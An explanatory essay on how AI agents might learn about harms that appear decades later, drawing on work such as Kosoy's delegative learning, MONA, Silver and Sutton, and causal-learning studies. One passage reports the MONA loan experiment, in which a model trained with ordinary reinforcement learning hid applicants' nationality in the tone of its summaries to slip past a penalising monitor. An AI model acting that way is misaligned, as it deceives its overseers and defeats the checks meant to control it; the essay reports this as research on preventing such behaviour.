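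But the commenter imagined an algorithm that gives a 5% probability to a world in which nuclear war is good, because war would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. It would start a war with 5% probability in each round. If nothing changed its beliefs, the chance of at least one war in 20 rounds would be 64%. Kosoy expected the algorithm to discard the hypothesis before acting on it, but she only sketched how this might work. This would be less of a problem for an algorithm that averaged over all the worlds instead of acting on one at a time, since a 5% chance of some benefit would hardly make up for a 95% chance of catastrophe.

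Both of them accept that an agent can reject something it has never tried. They disagree about whether a record supplies outcomes to copy or mechanisms to reason from. If it supplies only outcomes, the old register is evidence against the old insulating board but doesn't help the agent judge a board made from a new fibre. A learner that reasons from mechanisms could infer from medical reports that thin, durable fibres stay in the lungs and keep damaging them, and so be wary of a fibre that nobody has breathed yet. Similarly, no record contains the results of a large nuclear war, but such a learner could reason about them from measurements of what smoke does to sunlight and what cold does to harvests.

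Kosoy uses "learning" broadly enough to include this kind of reasoning. She assumes nothing about how the algorithm works internally and asks only what any algorithm could guarantee. The commenter thinks principles of thinking generalise further than learning theory can prove. If so, a record could be useful well beyond the cases in it, but nobody could say in advance how far.

Even recorded outcomes that an agent only copies can test its prior that effects are short-lived. One well-documented delay of 30 years refutes the claim that all effects fade within 30 days. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that late effects are rare, but a larger record can show how rare they are. An agent with no past cases must rely on its prior to decide whether a cheap board is worth the chance of later costs. If it has records of 200 earlier boards, 6 of which had such costs, it can estimate the chance at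 about 3%, well below the one in three at which the cheap board stops being worth buying.

### Learning from an advisor

An agent that can't work out the danger from a record may be able to watch someone who already knows about it. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or let an advisor decide and observe what the advisor does. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proves that this works if the advisor never takes a catastrophic action and always has at least a small probability of taking a nearly optimal one.

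The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a prediction of how the advisor would behave in each. It draws a world from the list and works out what would be best there. It acts on its own only if it can find an action that the advisor might take in every world still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. Each delegation is informative because the advisor's choice is more likely in some worlds than in others. The agent drops any world that becomes too improbable, so it needs to delegate less often over time.

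Suppose an experienced inspector advises the building agent, and the small probability is 5%. If the insulating board were the only nearly optimal choice, the inspector would approve it more than 5% of the time. The chance of the inspector never approving it in 100 decisions would then be less than 0.6%. If that happens, the agent has strong evidence that another choice is nearly optimal, even though it has observed nothing beyond day 30.

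Kosoy's theorem also limits the agent's regret to at most a constant times the fourth root of 1/t, where t is roughly the number of steps the agent cares about. This root is a tenth when t is 10,000 and falls to a hundredth only when t is 100 million.

The guarantee depends on the advisor knowing where the traps are. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents an earlier version with stricter conditions, acknowledges that the advisor must in some sense "know" the true environment. It calls this assumption unrealistic but explains that it can't simply be dropped, because of pairs of worlds like those in the two-button example.

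The essay also considers an advisor who has only beliefs about the world. If the agent takes those beliefs to be well calibrated, it eventually does about as well as anyone could by acting on them. The aim is to pass the designer's knowledge to the agent without writing all of it into a prior by hand. This transfers knowledge about long delays from a person to a machine but doesn't create any. An inspector who had never heard of the lung disease might occasionally approve the board, and the agent would take each approval as proof that the board was safe. Kosoy says that even the weaker conditions are unrealistic for humans, because they assume an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

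The commenter asked what would happen when the agent did something its advisor didn't understand, such as planning a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so an agent that imitated the advisor would write the explanation first. The commenter also worried that the scheme gave up on long-term predictions by the AI, since nobody can test them easily. Kosoy answered that it did so only where traps make testing impossible. In those cases the agent has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgement.

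### Who makes the prediction

In 2020 the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah discussed whether it makes sense for humans to make these predictions. Ngo had criticised myopic training because it requires the supervisor to foresee whatever the agent is supposed to achieve. The developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only had to recognise a won game. Ngo thought the program would have taken years or decades longer if they'd first had to understand the merits of every move. He also gave the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary training, a supervisor who can't tell whether the email is good can score it zero, then reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives.

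Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects, because nobody can wait 100 years to give feedback on a single action. If people can't trust the agent to choose actions they would consider good, a human has to make the prediction, possibly with the agent's help. Ngo had already accepted in his post that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must include some predictions, but he thought supervisors should still use the consequences they can observe. For example, after an agent has worked for a month, they can reward it for the results of what it did at the start.

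The two positions differ very little on a harm that takes 30 years to appear. Ngo's approach would help the building agent learn about leaking roofs if the city kept its files open for longer, but the agent would still need someone else's prediction about the fibre.

They also disagreed about how people make such judgements. Ngo thought that people mostly consider outcomes and how good they are. Shah thought that they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and noted that most people don't work out the consequences before rejecting the idea of killing one person for their organs to save five. Some rules of thumb are a kind of record. An inspector who rejects fibrous boards because "we don't use those any more" may be passing on a lesson from deaths they have never heard of. But the inspector would also reject a new fibre that dissolved harmlessly within a week, because the rule records that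 fibrous boards were harmful but not how they caused harm.

### Putting an overseer's foresight into training

Shah was later the senior author of the paper on MONA, Google DeepMind's method of training with an overseer's approval score. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model decide on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The model could therefore do much better by getting the nationality past the monitor.

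Over five runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model seems to have conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that very little money was left over. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, this model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score, which was about as high as possible without using nationality, did not change.

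Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on a frozen model's decisions. The frozen model completed the task from each summary, and they used its decision to score the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

This rules out learning from the consequences of the agent's own actions, but not from other experience. The overseer can put a lot of work into an approval, and Farquhar and colleagues mention entire research projects as a possibility. An overseer could spend a month in the archives finding out what happened to people who lived with similar boards. The agent can't manipulate those outcomes, because they happened before it existed.

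The experiments don't test whether anyone can foresee effects decades away. Both tasks with language models have only two steps, and the third experiment uses a toy world in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. In that experiment, the researchers added random noise to the approval score. With less noise, representing better foresight, the agent behaved well more consistently, but even with a lot of noise they could find a planning horizon at which it performed well without cheating. Random errors are fairly benign because they partly cancel out. An overseer who has never heard of the lung disease makes the same mistake about every fibrous board, so those errors don't cancel out.

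Partial foresight can also be worse than none. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised Ngo's objection that an overseer might foresee an attractive result but not the bad means the agent would use to reach it, and so give extra approval. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to give extra approval, and one who foresees both can refuse. Lindner agreed that the problem could occur, for instance if approval came from a prediction market, but he thought the other two cases were more likely. An overseer who read only part of the history could foresee the result but miss the means. Someone who had studied old heating bills but not old medical files would foresee 30 years of savings and strongly approve the insulating board.

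Lindner told Filan that he most wanted to see the method tested in more realistic settings. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement of each position and measuring how much better it became than the amateur. This would give some idea of how far an agent can surpass the overseer whose foresight it learns from.

### What a gradient can depend on

Training adjusts a model's parameters using gradients, which measure how small changes to those parameters would affect its score. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a model trained from 1 January to 1 July. No gradient can depend on what the model's actions cause more than six months later, because training has ended by then. A company could still reward the model during training for actions that seem likely to maximise long-term profit. Carlsmith argues that if the company's oversight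 is good enough, the policy with the highest reward might be one that actually pursues long-term profit. But the model might instead learn to pursue the short-term reward itself.

In Carlsmith's example, the gradient depends on the company's prediction of long-term profit, not on the profit itself. If the company is wrong about what is profitable, the model learns the same mistake, and nothing that happens after July can correct it.

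Training on records differs in that a gradient can depend on a real outcome that took decades to appear. A 1994 medical report can depend on what happened to people who breathed the fibre in 1962, and so can a gradient calculated from that report, although the model did not cause their exposure. If the report is wrong about the fibre, someone else who counted the same deaths may have written another that contradicts it, and the model can learn from both.

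## The view that records cannot replace the agent's own experience

An agent that reads a record of a 1994 death knows the cause only from a doctor's judgment. If the doctor was wrong, nothing in the agent's own 30 days of experience will correct the mistake. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton consider this a weakness of all learning from text. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that AI systems will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because the human data that can still improve them is running out.

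### Judgements and outcomes

People often train language models by reading an answer and rating it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the rater gives the score before anyone has seen what the answer leads to. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure results. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake is a better guide. An agent that learns only from prejudgement can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, so their knowledge limits how good it can become. (MONA's approval score is a deliberate use of prejudgement.)

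An agent trained on human text may also inherit human errors. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People abandoned such explanations by running experiments, and an agent that can't test its inherited beliefs becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". If the building agent had learned from all its textbooks that the dust was harmless, it would have believed this, and nothing in its thirty-day files would have contradicted it.

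In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said more bluntly that a model of the world lets a system predict what will happen, whereas language models only predict what a person would say. For Sutton, knowledge consists of claims about what will follow from an action or event, which a learner can test against what it experiences next. Patel objected that guessing the next word is also a prediction, and that training corrects the model when the guess is wrong. Sutton answered that the next word is what the model should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond.

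In an obituary, what the writer says is harder to separate from what happened. The writer chose the words because a man had died of lung disease, so a model that predicts them well has to learn something about fibres and lungs. But the model will also copy the writer's mistakes. If doctors in 1970 wrote "bronchitis" on the death certificates of people killed by the fibre, the model gets its best score by predicting "bronchitis".

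Patel also described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. Nobody can work out from scratch how to find a seal in the Arctic, kill it and prepare it without poisoning anyone, so young hunters copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". But when a harm takes 30 years to appear, an individual can learn little about it by trial and error, and people depend almost entirely on what others pass on.

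Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he says that prior knowledge and learning needn't conflict. He objects to systems that stop learning once people start using them, because the world is far more complex than any agent and far larger than everything on the internet, so an agent will keep meeting things that its training left out. Javed thinks that simulations are useful if the agent builds them from its own experience, because it can then correct them when they are wrong.

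None of this correction can happen until the outcomes arrive. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years, but they acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and that even a drug designed with AI needs lengthy trials. They suggest that this delay might usefully slow AI's improvement of itself.

If a harm takes 30 years to appear, an agent's grounded rewards would have to come from earlier measurements. Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that looks for stronger materials using measurements such as tensile strength from a simulator. The insulating board might do very well on such a test. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice when a reward is producing bad behavior and adjust it, but by the time anyone noticed the lung disease, the board could be in walls all over the city.

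### Findings without the process of finding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts imitation for a different reason. He thinks a language model can imitate someone before or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the way that person changes in between. In his view, a model trained on the diaries of a thousand students would learn the subject and the usual beginners' misconceptions. He doesn't think it would learn a general process of making sense of things that would let it invent a new field by itself.

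Medical archives record that the fibre causes disease, and perhaps also the mistakes doctors made before discovering this. To judge a new fibre, the city may need whatever led those doctors to suspect something their patients had breathed 30 years earlier. If Byrnes is right, a model could have all the information about the old fibre and still be unable to investigate the new one in a similar way.

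One objection is that people do invent new fields, so a model that can't has simply failed to imitate them well enough. Byrnes accepts that language models have deep and wide knowledge when they answer a question, but claims that they can't keep building on their own discoveries for the equivalent of centuries without human input. He thinks this would require continual changes to the model itself, and some access to the truth to determine which changes to keep.

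When Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas people have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can learn about delayed effects from records, because a computer can check a formal proof in seconds but can't check a thirty-year forecast about someone's lungs that quickly.

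### How an accurate record can mislead

Even an error-free record can mislead a reader about causes. Suppose doctors give a drug to some of their patients, and someone counts how many die over the next ten years.

| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild illness | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
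| Everyone | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the doctors gave it mainly to the patients who were most likely to die. If the record leaves out how severe each illness was, a reader sees only the bottom row, where 42% of treated patients died compared with 28% of untreated ones, and may conclude that the drug kills people. This is called confounding. A common cause of the action and the outcome, here severity, makes the action look more or less effective than it is.

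A larger record doesn't help. With two million patients, the rates would still be 42% and 28%, and the reader would only become more confident in the wrong answer. The problem has the same form as the unobservability objection. A record that omits severity would be just as probable in a world where all the patients are equally ill, doctors prescribe the drug by tossing a coin, and it kills an extra 14 of every 100 patients who take it. The likelihood ratio between that world and the real one is therefore 1.

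The old register of people who lived with the insulating board could mislead in the same way. It contains more cases of lung disease than normal, but if the city had used the cheap board mainly in housing for shipyard workers, something they breathed at work might have caused the disease. Confounding can also hide a harm. If builders had used the board mostly in suburbs full of healthy young families, the residents might have had no more disease than the rest of the city, even if the board was harmful.

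Long delays make confounding worse. Someone's job, income and smoking habits influence which flat they rent. These factors barely affect their risk of serious lung disease over 30 days, so they hardly confound the flat's effect, but over 30 years they can affect the risk a great deal. Older records are also less likely to include these factors, because clerks wrote down only what seemed relevant at the time.

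Suppose 5 common causes matter for a quick effect, and each independently has a 90% chance of being in the file. The file will contain all 5 about 59% of the time. If 15 common causes matter for a slow effect, and each independently has a 70% chance, the file will contain all 15 only about once in 200 times. Statisticians can adjust for the recorded causes, but adjusting for the rest requires further assumptions or other data.

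### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Another problem arises when a model starts to act on what it has learned from other people's choices. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). They distinguish it from confounding in observational data, although both result from a hidden common cause.

In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't show what the expert knew, and in all of them the opened box contains the prize. The model therefore becomes very good at predicting the expert's results. But when the model chooses, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the real chance is one half.

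The expert knew what was in the boxes, so the expert's choice was evidence about them. The model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence too, as if the expert had made it. To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues treat the model's actions as interventions, so the model updates its beliefs about where the prize is when it sees what is inside a box, but not when it chooses one.

They also simulated a version with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model plays machine 3 and treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the model divides those odds by 3, which leaves them twice as high as before the play.

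Ortega and colleagues show three twenty-round runs of this model. In two of them, it mostly played a wrong machine. In three runs with a model that treated its actions as interventions, that model was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

The building agent is even less likely to correct its mistake. Suppose inspectors with access to laboratory results approved 95% of safe boards and 5% of dangerous ones. A model trained on their files approves a new board after rating it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the model then treats its own approval as an inspector's, it will rate the board 19 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. A gambler's losses may eventually correct a belief like this, but the lung disease takes longer to develop than the agent's 30 days.

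Self-delusion could also affect the records that later models learn from. Ortega and colleagues warn that if people add a model's writing to its training data, retraining will only confirm its mistakes.

The effect is small when a model can observe most of what the expert knew. Developers can also prevent it during training if an expert can show what they would have done at each step. An advisor like the one in Kosoy's scheme might do this, but the inspectors of 1962 can't. Ortega and colleagues called learning to act from recorded demonstrations alone an open problem. They argued that more recordings won't solve it, because the learner needs a hypothesis about what the experts knew.

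### A theorem about correlations

In the May 2026 preprint *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo claim that language models can't reliably work out causes from correlations after ordinary training. They study puzzles in which a model reads statements such as "A correlates with B" and decides whether a causal claim follows. They report that GPT-4, with no special training, scores only 29.1 out of 100 on a standard set of these puzzles.

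Part of the difficulty affects every learner. Suppose A causes B, which causes C (a chain). The three can show the same correlations as they would if B caused both A and C (a fork). Without further assumptions, no amount of observational data on A, B and C can distinguish the two. Someone who changes A and watches C can tell them apart, because C responds only in the chain.

Roy and Parbhoo's theorem concerns a different difficulty, in which the data do distinguish two causal graphs but the texts describing the two cases are nearly identical. They represent a language model as a kernel predictor, which places each text in a fixed space of features and calculates a score from its position. The score can differ between two texts by at most

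Bκ√(2δ)

Here B limits how steeply the score changes across the space, κ limits how far a text can lie from the origin, and δ measures how different the two texts are. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ is inversely proportional to the square of the number of variables, so doubling the number of variables would divide δ by four and halve the largest possible difference in score.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that B stays bounded and that the features barely change during training, which theorists call the lazy regime. Roy and Parbhoo don't establish whether the obstacle remains once a network leaves this regime by learning new features. Their main illustration is also inconsistent, because the body of the preprint calls a chain and a fork distinguishable from data, while an appendix treats the same pair as indistinguishable. The appendix is correct if the data contain only correlations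 and independencies.

Roy and Parbhoo trained a fairly small language model on 1.3 million artificial puzzles about variables with no real-world meaning. Its accuracy fell from 70% on puzzles with 7 to 10 variables to 35% on those with 21 to 24. But the correct answer to every puzzle in this test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

Roy and Parbhoo's proposed solution is surprising if text can't teach a model about causes. They ask an unmodified language model questions such as whether D would change if someone set the value of A, and a separate program uses the answers to choose between causal graphs. The best version scored 93.2 on the standard puzzles. The answers come from a model that learned largely from text, and nobody carries out the interventions, but Roy and Parbhoo argue that reliable answers are logically equivalent to experimental results.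 It is also unclear why the theorem wouldn't apply to these questions, since each comes with the same long list of correlations, and the answers "yes" and "no" differ by only one word.

*Why LLMs Can't See Cause* (Yanjiang, 2026), a popular summary of the preprint, makes the much broader claim that language models "mathematically cannot infer causation from passive data". Yanjiang mentions the lazy regime but attributes the limitation to the data. One illustration is a model that has read every scientific paper with all mention of experiments removed, whereas real models learn from papers that still describe experiments.

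### Experiments that other people ran

Those experiments are the direct reply to the causal argument. Suppose the doctors had tossed a coin to decide which of their 200 patients got the drug. On average, 50 severe and 50 mild patients would have received it, and 30 of those 100 would have died, compared with 40 of the 100 who didn't. A journal article that reported only these two death rates would give a reader the right answer, even if nobody had measured severity. The reader would not need to intervene, because the doctors' coin toss had already broken the link between severity and treatment.

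Explanations in text can also help. A reader who knows that doctors tend to give strong drugs to their sickest patients has a reason to distrust the 42% death rate, even if the record doesn't mention severity.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further and argues that language models learn about causes in a way that parallels experiments. An experimenter changes one circumstance at a time and sees whether the result changes. A model that reads a huge amount of text finds many similar passages that differ in some detail, and it can learn which details affect the text that follows. However, a writer describes whatever happened and, unlike an experimenter, doesn't choose what to change. If two medical notes differ only in whether the patient received the drug, one patient may still have been sicker than the other, and comparing many such notes would lead to the same mistake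 as reading only the bottom row of the table.

The reply refutes the claim that a passive learner can't find out about causes, but it is weaker for effects that take 30 years. Nobody would randomly assign families to homes with a suspected poison and wait three decades, so evidence about such harms usually has to come from records without random assignment. A fibre invented last year has no trials, and somebody has to use it before any record can show whether a model's reasoning about it was right. Self-delusion also remains a problem, because it comes from how a model treats its own choices, and reading about other people's experiments doesn't change that.

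An agent that acts can randomise, which a reader can't do. If nobody had reason to think a new board more dangerous than the existing one, the building agent could toss a coin to decide which sites got the new board. Income, jobs and smoking would then no longer affect who lived with which board, at least when people first moved in. But the agent's files would close after 30 days, and anyone who wanted the result would have to look it up in a record decades later.

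## What models trained on records have been shown to learn about cause and effect

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an artificial agent can learn how to experiment before running any experiments itself. They trained it only on recordings of an expert's experiments, then let it run its own.

The simplest test has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The connections and their strengths change from one episode to the next. The expert first sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses the results of its experiments to choose an action. The agent learned to copy the expert's actions.

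In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because something else affected both. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D. An agent that had only memorised which variables affected E in the recordings would have ignored D, but this agent experimented, found the new connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a signal marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to test exactly those five, even for combinations of variables missing from the recordings.

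These recordings avoid the problem that Ortega and colleagues described, in which an expert opens the right box because of something the learner can't see. The expert in these recordings starts out ignorant, and the learner sees everything the expert finds out.

The agent did much worse when it could only watch the variables, so its success depended on being able to experiment during the test. The building agent would have trouble doing the same, because any experiment it ran would end on day 30.

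Explanations can teach an agent which feature matters even when the outcomes in its training data cannot. In another set of tasks, the agent had to pick the odd one out among objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, where only one of these features determined the reward. In one version, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in all three, so the features were perfectly confounded. The researchers also trained the agents to predict a written explanation of each outcome. Agents trained on explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, even when other objects were unique in colour or texture, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

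So a sentence in a record can answer a question that the recorded outcomes leave open. But the outcomes in this version fitted every explanation equally well, so they could not have corrected a false one. If documents in the city's archive attributed the residents' lung disease to damp, and every flat with the insulating board was also damp, a model might learn that damp was the cause rather than the board.

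Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They described the odd-one-out game in words and showed the model four worked examples. In each example, the feature that mattered was one of the same two. The model then played a game in which the third feature mattered. It could choose suitable experiments and use the results, but only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers had tried ten sets of examples on practice games and used the best set, so the test conditions were favourable.

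The paper lists other limits, including small causal structures without feedback loops and agents that can take only a few kinds of action. The researchers expect that agents with some active training will generally learn more robust strategies. The most important limit for the question of delay is that every effect in these experiments appears as soon as the agent acts.

### When the cause and the effect are in different documents

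A clerk records in 1962 that a block of flats contains the board, and a doctor records a death in 1994. Neither document mentions the other, so a model that learns from both has to connect the two records.

Treutlein and colleagues studied this kind of joining in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various well-known cities. No single statement identifies City 50337, but together they imply that it is Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour. The study used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements on each. The models correctly named the city a label stood for 56% of the time. When asked which food was eaten there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. The models had to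 answer without writing out any reasoning and without the statements in the prompt.

In another task, which is closer to a disease register, the training documents contained the results of individual coin flips, and the model had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling with 90% accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but a model trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than a model trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin a model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4.

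Training can therefore teach a model a rate from single cases scattered across many documents. A model would have to learn this way to work out from death notices how often people who breathed the fibre fell ill. By a similar standard, it would take about 1,100 life histories to tell the harmful world, with a disease rate of 1 in 200, from the harmless one, with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

However, every statement about City 50337 used the same label, so the documents were easy to group. In an archive, related records may not share a label. A permit might link the board to an address, a rent book might link the address to a tenant, and a death notice might link the tenant to a disease. Researchers use the term "two-hop reasoning" for going from one fact to a second and from there to the answer. The food question was an easy case, because the model had to work out the country first but already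 knew a lot about French food.

The same models were much weaker at combining two things they had just learned. Treutlein and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 simple arithmetic functions from examples, then asked it to apply one to the result of another. It beat the baseline by only 6%, although it had been trained on such combinations of other functions. Earlier studies had found a more basic failure, the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". Such a model might read that Mr Jones lived at 12 Mill Street and be unable to say who lived at 12 Mill Street. *Connecting the Dots* cites evidence from 2024 that models sometimes do join two facts internally.

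These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5. The models also had to connect facts without writing out their reasoning. An agent with access to the archive could look up the tenant, then the death notice, and write down each step. But it would still need a reason to look, and nothing in a 1962 permit suggests searching death notices from 1994.

A model that combines information from different documents must also distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier findings that models learn more from a source that other training data support than from one that other training data contradict. This could help with an archive in which the manufacturer described the dust as harmless in its leaflets but the hospital's files show otherwise.

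The design of *Connecting the Dots* could test delayed effects directly. A researcher could remove every document that says the fibre causes disease, keep the permits, rent books and death notices, train a model on what remains, and ask it what the fibre does. Treutlein and colleagues similarly wanted to know whether a model could recover dangerous knowledge that developers had censored from its training data. But none of their five tasks involves time, and they thought the models they tested were unlikely to combine evidence in the more complex ways that realistic cases require.

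### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Another approach starts from what an agent can do and works out what it must have learned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned a world model if it does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals with several steps. A world model here is a description of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. The theorem requires the agent's chance of success on every such goal to be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best achievable chance is 80%, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

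An observer can reconstruct an approximate world model from such an agent's choices alone. For example, the observer could ask the agent to choose between aiming for a valve to open at least seven times in ten attempts and aiming for it to open fewer than seven times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, which shows roughly how often the valve opens. More questions of this kind narrow the estimate.

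The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which only pursue goals that succeed or fail at the next step. To choose well, such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. For example, a builder can know that brick is safer than straw without knowing how often either one burns.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees the complete state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that less capable agents must contain a world model too. This brings the theorem closer to covering the building agent, which doesn't see the complete state of the world because it never observes anyone's lungs.

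We can use the theorem to conclude that an agent understands delayed effects only after establishing that it reliably achieves goals that depend on them. An agent that reliably achieves "nobody in these flats has lung disease in 2056" must know something about the fibre, but nobody can find out within 30 days whether an agent reliably achieves that. An agent that succeeds at every goal that can be settled within a month must have a good model of invoices and complaints, but the theorem doesn't imply that it knows what the fibre does.

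### Long in steps, short in time

Researchers who study "long-horizon" agents usually measure the horizon in steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's horizon as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent needs to complete it. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones online has a horizon of 8. Approving the insulating board has a horizon of 1, although the harm comes 30 years later. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and found that performance fell as they added steps that depended on one another. This suggests that agents will have trouble searching an archive through dozens of linked queries, but it doesn't show how well they understand slow effects.

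The number of steps in a process bears on whether a model that has learned each step separately can put together the whole. Medical reports, for example, might describe each of the lung disease's ten stages separately. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, trained language models from scratch on an artificial problem with the same structure, in which the model must combine starting materials, recipe by recipe, into a target item. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 to 20.

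A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but less than 1% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the available middle-length examples to the training data raised success on middle-length tasks to 52%. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples but no long ones solved 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%.

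If this carries over to records, a few complete life histories could be worth more than a large number of reports that each cover one stage. That is far from certain, because these were new models that knew only invented recipes. In the same study, when the training data had two kinds of example with poor decisions for every kind with good ones, success on middle and long tasks fell almost to zero, though the models kept some of their ability on short ones. This matters for historical archives, which contain plenty of poor decisions. The recipe steps also have no duration, so a sequence of 20 steps doesn't correspond to any length of time.

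*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict the results of a sequence of actions in three simulated settings. The models predicted up to 10 actions ahead in a text version of a science laboratory and up to 20 in text adventure games. Steps correspond to a length of time only in the third setting, CEO-Bench, which simulates a company week by week. There, the model reads the company's history and a list of planned decisions, such as on price and spending, and predicts its cash, subscribers, enterprise customers and open problems up to 10 weeks later.

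Many forecasting models predict one week and then use that prediction to predict the next, so their mistakes accumulate. Wang, Gao and colleagues instead had a model write, in a single pass, a list of the changes that each decision would cause. A simple program then applied those changes. A score of 100 in the table means that all four figures are exactly right.

| Forecaster | 1 week ahead | 5 weeks ahead | 10 weeks ahead |
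|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 without special training | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one week at a time | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained model, straight to the final week | 89.0 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| Trained model that lists the changes | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

A forecaster can score well without having learned what the decisions do, because a company's recent history is a good guide to the next few weeks whatever its managers decide, as the first row of the table shows. So the researchers continued one history in different ways, with rapid expansion in one version and cost-cutting in another. They then checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of the decisions the model was given than to the outcomes of the other versions. After they corrected for how similar the outcomes were, only the model that listed the changes passed.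 The other two trained models in the table did slightly worse than a forecaster that ignored the decisions, even though one of them scored 74.8 at ten weeks.

A model could have the same weakness with records about health. It might use people's age and income to forecast accurately how many in a district will be ill in 30 years, yet get the effect of the board wrong or miss it altogether. A test of whether a model has learned about delayed effects would have to vary the action.

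These models also learned from complete simulated histories that included the company's figures for every week and had delays no longer than those in the test. Ten weeks is longer than the building agent's feedback horizon but less than 1% of 30 years.

### Models that have not read the future

A tester could check whether a model can predict slow effects by asking it about old cases whose outcomes are now known, but the model's training data probably includes those outcomes. For example, a current language model's warning about asbestos repeats what people have already found out, so it is little evidence that the model could have predicted the disease. Researchers call this problem lookahead bias. The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text written before a chosen date.

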